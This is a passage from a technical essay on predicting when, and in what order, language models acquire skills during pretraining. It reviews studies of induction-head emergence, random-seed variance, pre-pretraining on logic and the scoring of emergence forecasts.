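where ε is the share of the initial loss that has to disappear (0.8 in their simulations). With d = 64, lengthening the sequence from 256 to 512 vectors makes the plateau about 2.2 times as long.

They then trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a more realistic version of the task. These also improved suddenly, but the plateau grew as T^0.80 × d^1.29, compared with about T^0.99 × d^0.49 in the simplified model. The optimiser, architecture and task all affected the exponents.

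In a further experiment, the model had to find the partner of a given token in a list of pairs. The time to emergence grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and the number of distinct tokens to the power 0.79. Doubling the number of pairs multiplied this time by 4.8, and doubling the vocabulary multiplied it by 1.7. Tasks with many distractors should therefore emerge late, and the size of the delay depends on the kind of difficulty.

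Repetition shortens the plateau. If the important token appears B times in a passage of T tokens, the plateau in the simplified model lasts about as long as it would for a passage of T/B tokens. In the task with pairs, repetition within a passage made the ability emerge up to four times as early, and asking about the same few tokens in many passages made it emerge up to twice as early. With too much repetition, the models learned strategies that failed on passages without it, such as choosing the most common answer.

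If search difficulty drives the order, two models with similar training text, architecture and training settings should share an order. Size alone may matter less. The best evidence that size matters less comes from a circuit that learns to copy.

### A formula for when copying emerges

An induction head is a part of a transformer's attention that continues repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier in a passage and the model has just read "Ada" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Lovelace". Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that predicts when these heads form. They used 29 models they trained themselves, with 50 million to 350 million parameters, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Over the course of training, they measured how strongly each model's best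 head attended to the right token in a random sequence repeated twice. They defined the emergence point as the end of the initial flat stretch in this measure.

Their main fit is

updates = e^13.263 × B^(−0.369) × C^(−0.616),

where an update is one training step, the batch size B is the number of passages per update and the context length C is the number of tokens per passage. For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048. The constant e^13.263 is about 575,000. Dividing it by 1,024^0.369 (about 12.9) and by 2,048^0.616 (about 110) gives roughly 410 updates, or 850 million tokens. This is less than 0.3% of the way through a Pythia run.

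Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to six of the combinations of batch size and context length, with three seeds for each. The average constants were 13.54, −0.47 and −0.59, and the formula accounted for 97% of the variation. With these constants, the formula predicts the same event at about 330 updates, so the choice of fit changes the forecast by about a fifth.

Across all 35 models, the correlation between predicted and observed emergence points, measured in tokens, is 0.986. This probably overstates the formula's accuracy, because the predicted and observed values are both updates multiplied by the same batch size and context length. A fairer test is to fit the formula to 28 models and predict the other seven. In five such tests, it accounted for between 77% and 93% of the variation, which is still very good for a forecast that needs only two settings, both known before training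 starts.

Adding the number of parameters to the formula didn't improve it. Copying therefore seems to emerge at about the same point in small and large models that use the same settings. This supports transferring that point from one model size to another, though not necessarily the later ones. Aoyama and colleagues did not test models above 7 billion parameters.

The training text can also prevent the heads from forming. In one experiment, an earlier pair could repeat at 10% of the tokens in the controlled part of each passage. Heads formed if the pair repeated at least 30% of the time it could, but not if it repeated only 10% or 20% of the time. Models with a context length of 16 or less never formed the heads on ordinary text.

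### The training recipe can change the order

Larger batches and longer contexts make copying emerge after fewer updates but more tokens, because each update contains more text. Copying emerges after e^13.263 × B^0.631 × C^0.384 tokens, where B is the batch size and C is the context length. If other skills respond differently to these settings, changing the settings alone can change the order in which skills emerge.

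For example, suppose that some other skill always emerges after 300 million tokens.

| Recipe | Copying emerges after | Other skill emerges after | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 16, context 1,024 | 47 million tokens | 300 million tokens | Copying |
| Batch 1,024, context 2,048 | 850 million tokens | 300 million tokens | Other skill |

The text and the architecture could be identical in both runs. But the other skill is invented, and real skills may respond to the recipe much as copying does. Aoyama and colleagues cite earlier work by two of them that found batch size had a similar effect on when attention starts to follow sentence structure. If the recipe shifted every skill by the same factor, it would change when skills emerge but not their order.

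The data Liu and colleagues used can't show such a reversal, because copying would have emerged before their first checkpoint under either recipe. It is an open question whether batch size and context length also change the order of later skills, such as translation and arithmetic.

In studies of attention, Zucchet and colleagues found that longer sequences delay emergence, while Aoyama and colleagues found that they make it happen after fewer updates. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also puts more tokens and more repeated pairs into each update. In ordinary text the extra material outweighs the extra difficulty, whereas the task with pairs isolates the difficulty. A longer context could therefore bring forward a skill that ordinary text exercises constantly and delay one that depends on a single distant clue.

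Early copying is also a poor sign of how well training is going overall. With a context length of 1,024 and a fixed billion tokens of text, increasing the batch size from 4 to 512 made copying emerge after fewer and fewer updates. But the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64 and rose at larger sizes. A forecaster who saw copying emerge early could therefore be wrong to conclude that the model's other capabilities would also emerge early.

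### Telling the causes apart

In most test suites, the proposed causes all predict much the same order. For example, translating a word and then spelling it backwards is rarer in text than translation alone, takes more steps, and requires the ability to translate. The average correlation of 0.81 between models is therefore compatible with any mixture of the causes. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one property of a task while keeping the others fixed.

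In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 artificial puzzles that were equally complex but differed in frequency. The network tended to learn the more common puzzles earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Even in this controlled setting, frequency did not completely determine the order.

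They then built "child" puzzles whose answer combines the answer to a "parent" puzzle with one further step, and varied only how often the two appeared in training. When children were 1.1 times as common as parents, the network learned the parents first. When children were five times as common, it learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parents. Composition therefore predicts the order only when the parts are common enough relative to the puzzles built from them.

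Minniti and colleagues explain this with a formula in which the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p. Here p is how often the training data needs the skill, and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network already knows. For example, suppose that the parent has κ = 1 and p = 1, and that the child has κ = 4 from scratch but κ = 1 once the network knows the parent. If the child's frequency is 1.1, learning it from scratch would take 4/1.1 = 3.6 units of time. The network learns the parent after 1 unit and then needs only 0.9 more for the child. If the child's frequency is 5, learning it from scratch takes 0.8 units, so it comes before the parent. (The κ values are invented for this example.)

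Minniti and colleagues also trained a small transformer to turn numerals into English words, such as "346" into "three hundred forty six", and extracted candidate units of skill from its checkpoints. The units the network acquired later were useful on fewer examples and involved more groups of weights. This fits the formula, although the number of weight groups is only a rough stand-in for difficulty. They acknowledge they have not tested their theory on natural language or large language models.

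Huang and colleagues added puzzles to ordinary pretraining text and showed that frequency can determine the order when the puzzle stays the same. Their results don't show whether frequency outweighs composition or simplicity when those differ too. They suggest that increasing a task's frequency might teach it more efficiently than using a larger model. If developers do this for the abilities they want most, an order from earlier models will place those abilities too late.

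The proposed causes therefore give a forecaster different things to check before using an old order for a new model.

| Cause | Which task comes first | When the order should carry over | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The one that the text calls for more often | Both texts call for the tasks at similar rates | A different mixture of text |
| Composition | The part, before the whole | Both models build the whole from the part | A whole that is much more common than its part |
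| Simplicity | The simpler or stronger pattern | Almost any model trained by gradient descent | Different data, if "simple" partly means common |
| Search difficulty | The one whose clues are easier to find | Similar text, architecture and training settings | A different batch size, context length or optimiser |

A stronger test for language models would add a composite task and its parts to the pretraining text at several relative frequencies, and repeat the runs with different batch sizes. If models still learned the parts first when the parts were rarer, that would suggest composition affects the order more than frequency does. If the order changed with batch size, forecasters would need to know the training settings even for models trained on identical text.

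## Why the order can differ: chance, data and post-training

Even models whose training differs only in the random seed can learn tasks in different orders. Studies that repeat the same training run many times find that chance plays a large role.

### One recipe, hundreds of outcomes

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* studies small transformers trained on two tasks, with 250 seeds at every model size for the first and 200 for the second. In the first task, the model counts upwards from one number to another. It trains on sequences of up to 30 numbers and is tested on sequences of 60. The second task is addition with the digits in reverse order, with training on up to 35 digits and a test on 40. To pass either test, a model needs a method that works beyond the lengths it trained on.

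At many sizes, most runs did either well or badly on the long problems, with few in between. As the addition models got larger, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Scores from single runs can jump between sizes even when the chance of success rises smoothly. As an invented example, suppose that the chance of success at five model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and that a successful run scores 90% on the test and a failed run scores zero. The average score then rises evenly, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. But a developer who trains one model at each size sees only scores of zero and 90%. In 57% of cases, the scores make one clean jump, which can come between any two neighboring sizes. In 41% of cases, a larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded.

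The researchers found that performance on the counting puzzle jumped at a particular size with some seeds and climbed steadily with others.

Wei and colleagues' survey contains one model per size, so if one family needed one size step more than another to learn a task, the difference may be due to chance. Chance doesn't explain every failure, though. Every one-layer model failed to count to the longer length, however wide it was, although these models were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on. On addition, highly successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, but the typical run succeeded only at larger sizes. The task seems to set a minimum size, above which the random seed determines which models succeed. Someone with one run per size would mistake the size at which the typical run succeeds for that minimum.

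A change in the odds of a run succeeding can also produce a dip in average accuracy. As the counting models got wider, their average accuracy fell and then rose because the share of successful runs did. The successful runs kept improving throughout.

The addition runs also clustered under a continuous metric, the highest single-token loss in each test sequence, averaged over the sequences.

### Splits in real language models

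Training hundreds of language models from scratch would cost too much. The researchers instead took two base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained each whole model further on different mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

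When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to 0%. At 10% they split into two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or better. Guessing earns 25%, so a score near zero means that the model isn't producing valid answers. The two clusters therefore differ mostly in whether a run has relearned the multiple-choice format, which is a much narrower skill than knowing the material.

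At 10%, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did not split. All its runs scored around the guessing level or better. This fits the idea that larger models learn a task more reliably, but the larger model also went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not explain the difference. The number of runs is also unclear, since the main text gives 80 and an appendix on the larger model's mixtures gives 20. If 5% of runs failed, a set of 20 would include no failures 36% of the time.

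The split in the smaller model remained when the researchers measured the loss on the MMLU answers instead of accuracy, and a statistical test rejected a single hump (p < 0.001). The loss also showed clusters that were not visible in accuracy, both in the smaller model at 5% and in the larger model, so larger models may be less uniform than their accuracy suggests. The ordinary training loss formed one smooth hump across the 80 runs, with no sign of the split.

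Resetting the last layers is a rough substitute for repeating pretraining. All 80 runs inherit the same lower layers, so they can't differ in what those layers originally learned. The runs also have to repair damage that doesn't occur in normal pretraining.

A grammar experiment avoids this problem because its models were small enough to train from scratch 80 times per setting. The task was to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question moves the main verb's "does" to the front, while a cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, "doesn't". The question examples in training fitted both rules, but other sentences hinted at the correct one. When 90% of those hints favoured the correct rule, the three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most of the six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the cruder rule.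 The larger models were better on average but varied more from run to run. Under an 80% threshold, some of them would count as never having learned a task that others trained in the same setting had mastered.

### Ten runs of each Pythia model

Repeated Pythia runs show the same kind of chance variation during ordinary pretraining. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* covers ten runs each of models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and attributes the differences between runs to their starting weights. However, the runs seem to be those of *PolyPythias*, which reports that their data order also differed, so the order of the text may contribute to the spread.

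The researchers tested four skills: copying a string, repeating a word that appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Each test was a single prompt. The emergence point was the first checkpoint where the model's most likely next token was correct.

Runs of the same size learned to copy the string at widely different points in training. Some of the small models never learned it, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned each skill earlier on average. The sentence about two people was harder, and most runs with around 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, still got it wrong at the end of training.

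The probability of the right answer stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. The researchers inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first successful checkpoint into the one before, which recovered most of the gain. So chance seems to act by changing when the heads find the right tokens to attend to, which fits the theory that sparse attention is slow to learn.

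Their synthetic task gives the clearest case of a random order. The input is 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits records whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd. By design, the output bits are all equally complex to compute. A one-layer transformer learned them in sudden steps, and the order and timing varied between seeds. If they really are equally hard to learn, the expected rank correlation between the orders in two runs is zero.

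The Pythia experiments cover four elementary skills and no model above 410 million parameters. They also tested each skill with a single prompt, which is an unreliable way to date its emergence. Models learned to solve different prompts for the same task at different times, which is one reason the researchers used only one. An appendix compares the attention heads that the 410-million-parameter models used on several copying prompts. Only seven of the ten runs solved every prompt and were included, although all ten had solved the main one. Some of the apparently random variation in when a skill emerges may therefore come from the choice of prompt.

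### How an order can be stable and random at once

These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' average correlation of 0.81 between different models. Chance matters for the order of tasks that are similar in difficulty, but a correlation over a whole suite mostly reflects pairs of tasks that differ a lot in difficulty.

Suppose that task A emerges after 60 billion tokens on average and task B after 80 billion. Across seeds, each emergence point follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 billion tokens. About two-thirds of runs learn A between 40 and 80 billion tokens, and about two-thirds learn B between 60 and 100 billion. The two distributions overlap, so some runs learn B first. If the two emergence points vary independently, this happens in 24% of runs. A task C that emerges after 200 billion tokens on average, with the same spread, practically always comes last.

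What matters is the size of the gap relative to the noise.

| Gap between average emergence points (in standard deviations) | Usual task comes first | Two runs agree on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% |
| 2 | 92% | 86% |
| 3 | 98% | 97% |

The 16 equal parts of the synthetic task belong in the first row. Copying letters and three-step arithmetic, which are at opposite ends of Liu and colleagues' order, belong in or beyond the last row.

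The same model shows how much luck a correlation of 0.81 can hide. Let S be the standard deviation of the tasks' average emergence points, which measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty, and let σ be the standard deviation of one task's emergence point between seeds. The expected correlation between two runs is then

S² / (S² + σ²),

which equals 0.81 when σ is 0.48 times S. So the noise could be nearly half as large as the differences in difficulty. In a list of ten tasks whose difficulties follow a bell curve, the two in the middle are about a quarter of S apart. That is half a standard deviation of noise, so they come in their usual order only 64% of the time, while the first and last tasks almost never swap. The calculation blames luck for all the disagreement between models, although they also differ in size and text. On the other hand, tasks that neither model learned may have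 inflated the 0.81 to begin with.

Luck may also affect several tasks in the same way. If runs that learn A early also tend to learn B early, with a correlation of 0.5, a gap of one standard deviation puts A first in 84% of runs, compared with 76% if there is no correlation. In the Pythia runs, different copying prompts relied on many of the same heads, which is some reason to expect such a correlation within a task. But the ability to complete those prompts still emerged at different times, so relying on the same heads doesn't guarantee the same timing.

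Larger models learn each skill earlier and more reliably. Greater reliability makes the order more stable because it leaves fewer tasks unlearned, but earlier learning may not. The Pythia researchers suggest that every attention head searches for patterns independently, so a model with more heads finds them sooner. Suppose that the search is pure luck, with the same chance of success at every step, and that a small model needs 10 billion tokens on average to find the pattern for task A and 20 billion for task B. It learns A first in two-thirds of training runs. Doubling the number of heads halves both averages, but the model still learns A first in two-thirds of runs. Testing whether the order becomes more stable would require checking whether the spread of learning times across runs shrinks faster than the average.

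There is less evidence from repeated runs for models above 410 million parameters. The Qwen experiments reach 1.5 billion, but only with reset layers. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* cites 2024 work by Madaan and colleagues as evidence that performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem can vary a lot between runs at larger scales too. Heineman and colleagues also compared seeds, but to study noise in benchmark scores, not emergence points. Forecasters would need the standard deviation of an emergence point in a large model, and none of these studies reports it.

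### When the recipe moves the averages

Repeated runs would average out chance, but they wouldn't help if the new model's recipe has changed the tasks' average emergence points. The number of layers alone can reverse an order. The Pythia researchers compared their 16-bit puzzle with a second one, in which each row of coloured cells follows from the row above by one of 64 hidden rules. A one-layer transformer reliably solved the first puzzle but not the second. Models of the same width with eight or twelve layers failed to solve the first within 10,000 steps but did better and better on the second.

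Architecture had a similar effect. MLP-Mixer, a network that combines positions in the input with fixed learned weights instead of attention, learned the 16-bit puzzle far faster than a transformer but lagged behind on the coloured cells. These puzzles are artificial and were chosen to stress particular parts of the network. In natural text, Michaelov and colleagues found that three architectures learned word statistics in the same order.

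Amber and Crystal agree closely, which suggests that even a large shift in the general data mixture can leave the order of simple tasks mostly intact. A change aimed at one task may alter the order more. In the Qwen experiments, raising the share of exam questions from 5% to just over 20% took the smaller model from failing in most runs to producing valid answers in all of them. Tasks with little connection to exam questions would presumably not have moved as much, so MMLU could have overtaken any that lay between its old and new points of emergence.

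Even replacing one general web collection with another might matter. In a further experiment, the Pythia researchers trained 160-million-parameter models on C4 because they couldn't get the original training text. None of these models learned to copy the string within 5,000 steps (10 billion tokens), and the researchers suspect the change of text was the cause.

### Logic before language

Some researchers now train a model on artificial symbols before training it on natural language, a step they call pre-pretraining. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) first trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 2.6 billion tokens of formal logical derivations. For example, the model learned to derive "Q or P" from "G implies Q", "F implies P" and "G or F". Their generator combined 247 such rules into longer chains. They then kept the main body of the network, replaced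 the layers tied to the symbol vocabulary, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text.

They compared it with a standard run and with two other kinds of pre-pretraining, one on bracket-matching languages and one on sorting and set operations. They tracked the models' skills with Liu and colleagues' tasks.

| Training before language | Final perplexity | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks | Agreement with the standard run's order |
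|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard run) | 11.183 | 77.3% | n/a |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% | 0.77 (10 tasks) |
| Bracket languages | 11.074 | 80.3% | 0.80 (14 tasks) |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% | 0.80 (14 tasks) |

The model trained on logic reached a mean accuracy of 80% after 36 billion fewer tokens of language than the standard run, a difference of about a third of the whole run. The rank correlation between the two emergence orders is still 0.80, which supports the idea that the order of emergence carries over between runs better than the timing does. The number of tasks differs between pairs of runs, presumably because only tasks that emerged in both runs count. If so, shared failures don't inflate these correlations, though they may inflate Liu and colleagues'.

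Some of the other pairs agree less closely. The run that began with brackets and the one that began with logic correlate at only 0.56, although they have the same architecture and saw the same language text. The sorting and logic runs correlate at 0.90. Either the kind of pre-pretraining matters a lot, or the figures are mostly noise. With 14 tasks, a measured correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value between about 0.45 and 0.95. Cheng and colleagues also trained only one seed per condition for the full 100 billion tokens. They ran three seeds for 10 billion tokens each, but used them to compare the models' internal representations, not the order of tasks.

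The tests also add noise. One of the 17 tasks has a single question, and two others have six each. If all tasks count equally, whether a model gets that single question right changes its mean accuracy by almost six percentage points.

Cheng and colleagues selected the 17 tasks from a suite of 130, keeping those on which at least one of the pre-pretrained models reached 80%. This implies that those models failed to learn the other 113, so a comparison across all 130 would mostly have measured shared failures.

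The table also casts doubt on loss as a common measure of training progress. The models that started with brackets and those that started with logic reached the same perplexity on the same text with the same tokenization, but their mean accuracies differ by seven points. Du and colleagues' claim that models with equal loss perform equally well assumes the same training text, and these models were trained on different text before language training began. The gap may shrink with more seeds and larger tests. But if it is real, a training recipe can change which skills a model has without changing its loss.

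Pre-pretraining can also speed up some skills and not others. In their C4 experiment, the Pythia researchers pre-pretrained models on bracket languages and on patterns from simulated grids of cells. With both, models learned to repeat an earlier word sooner, but neither consistently helped them continue a numbered list. Four seeds are too few to be sure, but uneven speed-ups like these could change the order in which skills emerge.

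### After pretraining

None of these studies measured emergence order after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so they leave open whether the pretraining order survives either. Cheng and colleagues say they did not check whether the benefits of logic persist after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues limit their hypothesis to pretraining. This is a serious gap for forecasting because recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training.

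Post-training probably preserves at least part of the order. It starts from what the base model has learned, so a skill that depends on knowledge the base model lacks should still come late.

But developers choose what to reward. Suppose that a base model learns four tasks after 50, 100, 200 and 400 billion tokens, and that targeted post-training lets the fourth emerge after only 40 billion. The fourth task moves from last to first, and the rank correlation between the old and new orders is −0.2. In a suite of 91 tasks, the same move from last to first would leave the correlation at 0.93. The order would seem almost unchanged, but a forecaster who relied on the old order would have put the task that the developer cared about last instead of first.

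Indirect evidence suggests that such moves are possible. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* cites 2024 work by Snell and colleagues, who found that some tasks emerge at smaller scales if developers fine-tune the models on them. The small models apparently had the capacity but had seen too few examples. In the Qwen experiments, too, a larger share of exam questions was enough to make a small model answer them in the right form. Instruction tuning teaches models to answer in the expected form, so it could bring forward many tasks together if format was holding them back. Tasks limited by knowledge or by long chains of reasoning would probably move less.

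Chance also affects post-training. Dodge and colleagues (2020) found that starting weights and data order contributed equally to the differences between fine-tuning runs. A single post-trained model is therefore no better a guide to the average order than a single pretraining run.

Researchers could test whether post-training changes the order by applying the same post-training to every saved checkpoint of an open base model. They could note the earliest checkpoint whose post-trained version passes each task, then correlate that order with the base model's. Repeating the post-training with several seeds would show how much of any change is due to chance. A separate experiment could track one model through reinforcement learning and record the order in which it learns the tasks it still fails. This order could be completely different from the base model's even if the first experiment found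 no change, because the reward doesn't depend on how often a skill is needed in ordinary text.

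## Turning an order into a forecast and scoring it

An emergence order can be useful even if chance and changes in the training recipe alter it somewhat. Finding out how useful it is requires making forecasts from it and comparing their errors with those of simpler guesses.

### Building the forecaster

The forecaster first collects emergence points from earlier models, leaving out the target model, whose learning they want to forecast. All the earlier models get the same questions, scoring and absolute threshold. Averaging each task's rank over these models gives the consensus order. To forecast when each task will emerge, the forecaster averages the logarithms of the emergence points, so that 50 and 200 billion tokens average to 100 billion instead of 125. In Liu and colleagues' data, models of similar size agree much better than small models agree with large ones, so it makes sense to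 give more weight to earlier models close to the target's size.

Next, the forecaster tests the target's latest checkpoint and crosses off every task it passes. The first task left on the consensus list is the one forecast to emerge next.

Dates also depend on how fast the target is learning. For each task crossed off, the forecaster compares the target's emergence point with the consensus date and averages the differences on a logarithmic scale:

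s = mean of log₂(target's date / consensus date)

forecast date = consensus date × 2^s

If s is −1, the target needs half as many tokens as earlier models did, and the forecaster halves every remaining date.

This assumes that a faster model is faster by the same factor throughout training, not by the same number of tokens. Howe has some evidence for this. In his small models, attention to the previous token formed before the ability to continue repeated text. The gap between the two more than doubled when he halved the learning rate or the batch size, so a rule such as "975 steps later" would have failed. But across 80 runs, the first always formed at between 74% and 90% of the time the second took to emerge.

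Suppose the consensus dates for five tasks are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens, and a new model learns the first three after 5, 10 and 20 billion. It needed half as many tokens each time, so s is −1 and the forecasts for the other two are 40 and 80 billion. The model then learns them after 50 and 60 billion.

| Task | Consensus date | Shifted forecast | Observed | Error of shifted forecast | Error of consensus date |
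|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | 80 | 40 | 50 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Fifth | 160 | 80 | 60 | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Mean | | | | 0.37 | 1.05 |

The errors are in doublings, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two. The skill score compares the two means:

skill = 1 − (error of forecast / error of baseline) = 1 − 0.37/1.05 = 0.65.

Shifting the dates removed about two-thirds of the error. A score of 0 would mean the shift made no difference, and a negative score would mean it made the forecast worse.

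Coarse checkpoints can remove much of this skill. If every model in the example had checkpoints only every 20 billion tokens, the consensus dates would be 20, 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion tokens, and the new model would seem to learn the first three tasks at 20 billion and the last two at 60 billion. The estimated shift would be a third of a doubling instead of a whole one, and the skill score would drop to 0.36.

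The estimated shift is also biased if the forecaster calculates it during training. Suppose that two tasks both have a consensus date of 40 billion tokens, and that the new model will learn one at 28 billion and the other at 57 billion. The model is on schedule on average, but at 40 billion tokens the forecaster has seen only the first task emerge and concludes that the model is half a doubling ahead. Tasks that are running late don't enter the average until they emerge, so the forecasts come out too early. Statistical methods for censored data can reduce this bias by also using the fact that the second task has not emerged yet.

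### A score for each question

The natural score for forecasting which task comes next is the hit rate, the share of times the forecaster names the right task. In the example, the forecaster is right both times, but random guessing would have averaged 1.5 out of 2 because only two tasks were left.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of task pairs that the forecast puts in the right order. It penalizes near misses less and leaves out pairs that the target learned at the same time. Random orders score 50% on average.

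The score for "when?" is the mean error in doublings, as in the table. With errors in tokens, the last few tasks would dominate the mean, because the forecast for a task that emerges at 800 billion tokens can easily be off by more than the 50 billion tokens at which an earlier task emerges.

A forecast of whether a task will emerge by a certain date should be a probability. If the forecaster's errors on earlier models followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the shifted dates of 40 and 80 billion tokens imply probabilities of 95% and 35% that the fourth and fifth tasks will emerge by 70 billion tokens. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score can be the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Both tasks do emerge by then, so the average score is (0.05² + 0.65²)/2 = 0.21. The unshifted dates imply probabilities of 35% and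 1%, and score 0.70. The shifted forecast has a skill of 0.70 relative to the unshifted one, but only 0.15 relative to answering 50% to every question, which would score 0.25.

None of these scores reflects how early the forecast arrives. Howe predicted when each of his 30 runs would learn to continue repeated text, first from the early sign and then from the training loss. Both methods ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977, but the early sign gave a median warning of 975 steps and the loss gave 50. Howe concludes that a forecast needs separate scores for accuracy and lead time, because a method can get a perfect ranking by detecting the event as it happens. Scoring an emergence order therefore requires fixing in advance how much of the target's training the forecaster may see.

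### Simple forecasts that an order has to beat

A random order is the weakest competitor. Copying comes before three-step arithmetic in any sensible list, so almost any forecast will beat it.

The scores of a smaller finished model are a more serious alternative. A forecaster can rank tasks by the smaller model's accuracy and predict that the target model will learn them from highest to lowest. This takes one round of testing, instead of testing 20 checkpoints for each of several models. It works badly if the smaller model scores close to zero on many tasks, because then the ranking is mostly noise. Scoring by the probability the model gives to the correct answer may help. Heineman and colleagues tried this on a similar problem, using models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better model with a billion parameters. On GSM8K, a school mathematics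 test, ranking by accuracy got 46% of pairs right, which is worse than chance. When they scored both sizes by the probability of the correct answer, they got 77% right.

Softer metrics can still give a misleading order. Wu and Lo found that on some hard questions, the probability of the right answer dips as models grow. An order based on a small model near the bottom of the dip would put these questions last, even if a somewhat larger model would do better on them.

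For forecasts of whole learning curves, the obvious baseline is the average curve of the other tasks. It uses no knowledge of the task being forecast, but it still does well if most curves rise in roughly the same way.

Properties of the task itself, such as word frequency for vocabulary, may also predict the order without any earlier model. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models of different designs, with 37 to 109 million parameters, and recorded when each learned 611 common words from a checklist for young children. They counted a word as learned when the model was halfway between chance and its own best performance on that word, a kind of relative threshold. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 91% to 94% of the variation in the logarithm of the time at which the model learned it. Adding the word's length, concreteness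 and part of speech, and the length of the sentences it appears in, raised this only to 92% to 95%.

These percentages are close to skill scores, because they measure how much smaller the squared error is than if every word were given the average date. They slightly overstate how well frequency predicts, because Chang and Bergen fitted the relationship to the same words. An order taken from earlier models could therefore reduce the remaining error only a little, unless it captured something that frequency misses. For children, frequency accounted for about 1% of the variation.

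Length is a less reliable guide. Chang and Bergen's models learned longer words earlier than shorter ones of the same frequency, perhaps because short words tend to have more meanings. For tasks, a forecaster might predict the opposite order, with short answers first, because exact-match scoring penalises long answers.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, followed a million tokens through five training runs. Frequent tokens were learned earlier and varied less between runs. Frequency may therefore help a forecaster set both a predicted date and the range around it.

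How often a fact appears in the training text also predicts how likely a model is to recall it, but only after a delay. In checkpoints of an OLMo model, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) finds that this relationship is weak after 20 or 41 billion tokens, but that the correlation reaches 0.95 by 125 billion. A forecaster could probably predict which capitals a model will learn first by counting how often each one appears in the training text.

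Counting is harder for a task such as "work out who received the apples", because no single string marks its occurrences. A forecaster could instead ask an existing language model to guess. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-5 on predicting benchmark scores from descriptions of the benchmarks. Its predictions were off by about 15 percentage points on average, but it picked the higher of two scores well over half the time, especially when the actual gap was large. The emergence order from earlier models should at least predict better than such a guess, which is easy to get.

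### Trying it on eight puzzles

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing and sorting numbers, checking whether a string has an odd number of ones, addition, finding remainders after division, and multiplication. A task counted as learned when accuracy reached 50% at three checkpoints in a row. Billa didn't use the dates when some models learned the tasks to forecast when another would, but the published dates for the medium-difficulty tasks are detailed enough to do so.

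Each model's order can be forecast by ranking the puzzles by their average rank in the other five models. These forecasts have a pairwise accuracy of 94% (counting a tie in the forecast as half right), which is a skill of 0.88 against random orders. Somebody who knew only that addition, remainders and multiplication are harder than the other five puzzles, and guessed the rest, would get 78%, and the skill against this baseline is 0.74. The models saw equal numbers of each puzzle, so frequency can't explain the order. Answer length can't either, because the models learned to copy five digits long before they learned to add two-digit numbers, whose sums have at most three digits.

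Most of the errors come from one pair. Three of the models learned remainders before multiplication, and three learned multiplication first. When one model is left out, most of the remaining five learned the pair in the opposite order from the omitted model, so the forecast got this pair wrong all six times, while random guessing would average three right out of six. Leave-one-out tests therefore slightly understate an order's accuracy when models are evenly divided.

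Predicting dates is a tougher test than predicting order. The forecaster can average the dates on which the five smaller models learned each puzzle, then use the five easier puzzles to estimate how far the largest model's dates shift from those averages. The forecaster can then apply that shift to the averages for the three hard puzzles to try to predict when the largest model would learn them.

| Forecast for the 151-million-parameter model | Addition | Remainders | Multiplication | Mean error in doublings |
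|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five smaller models | step 3,780 | 4,640 | 4,790 | 0.48 |
| The same, shifted | 2,280 | 2,800 | 2,890 | 0.25 |
| Copy of the 85-million-parameter model's dates | 3,500 | 3,600 | 3,500 | 0.17 |
| Observed | 2,600 | 3,500 | 3,400 | |

The shift halves the error of the plain average, for a skill of 0.48. But copying the dates from the next smaller model does better still, and against that baseline the skill is −0.45. One reason may be that Billa trained the three smallest models with a learning rate three times as high, so their dates come from a different training setup. Three puzzles and one target model are far too few to show that copying is generally better, but they do show that whether a forecast looks good can depend on the baseline.

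Billa also tried to predict the order from the effective number of dimensions in the networks' internal representations of each puzzle. This measure distinguished hard puzzles from easy ones 93% of the time, but within each group it did no better than chance.

### Predicting whole curves from internal representations

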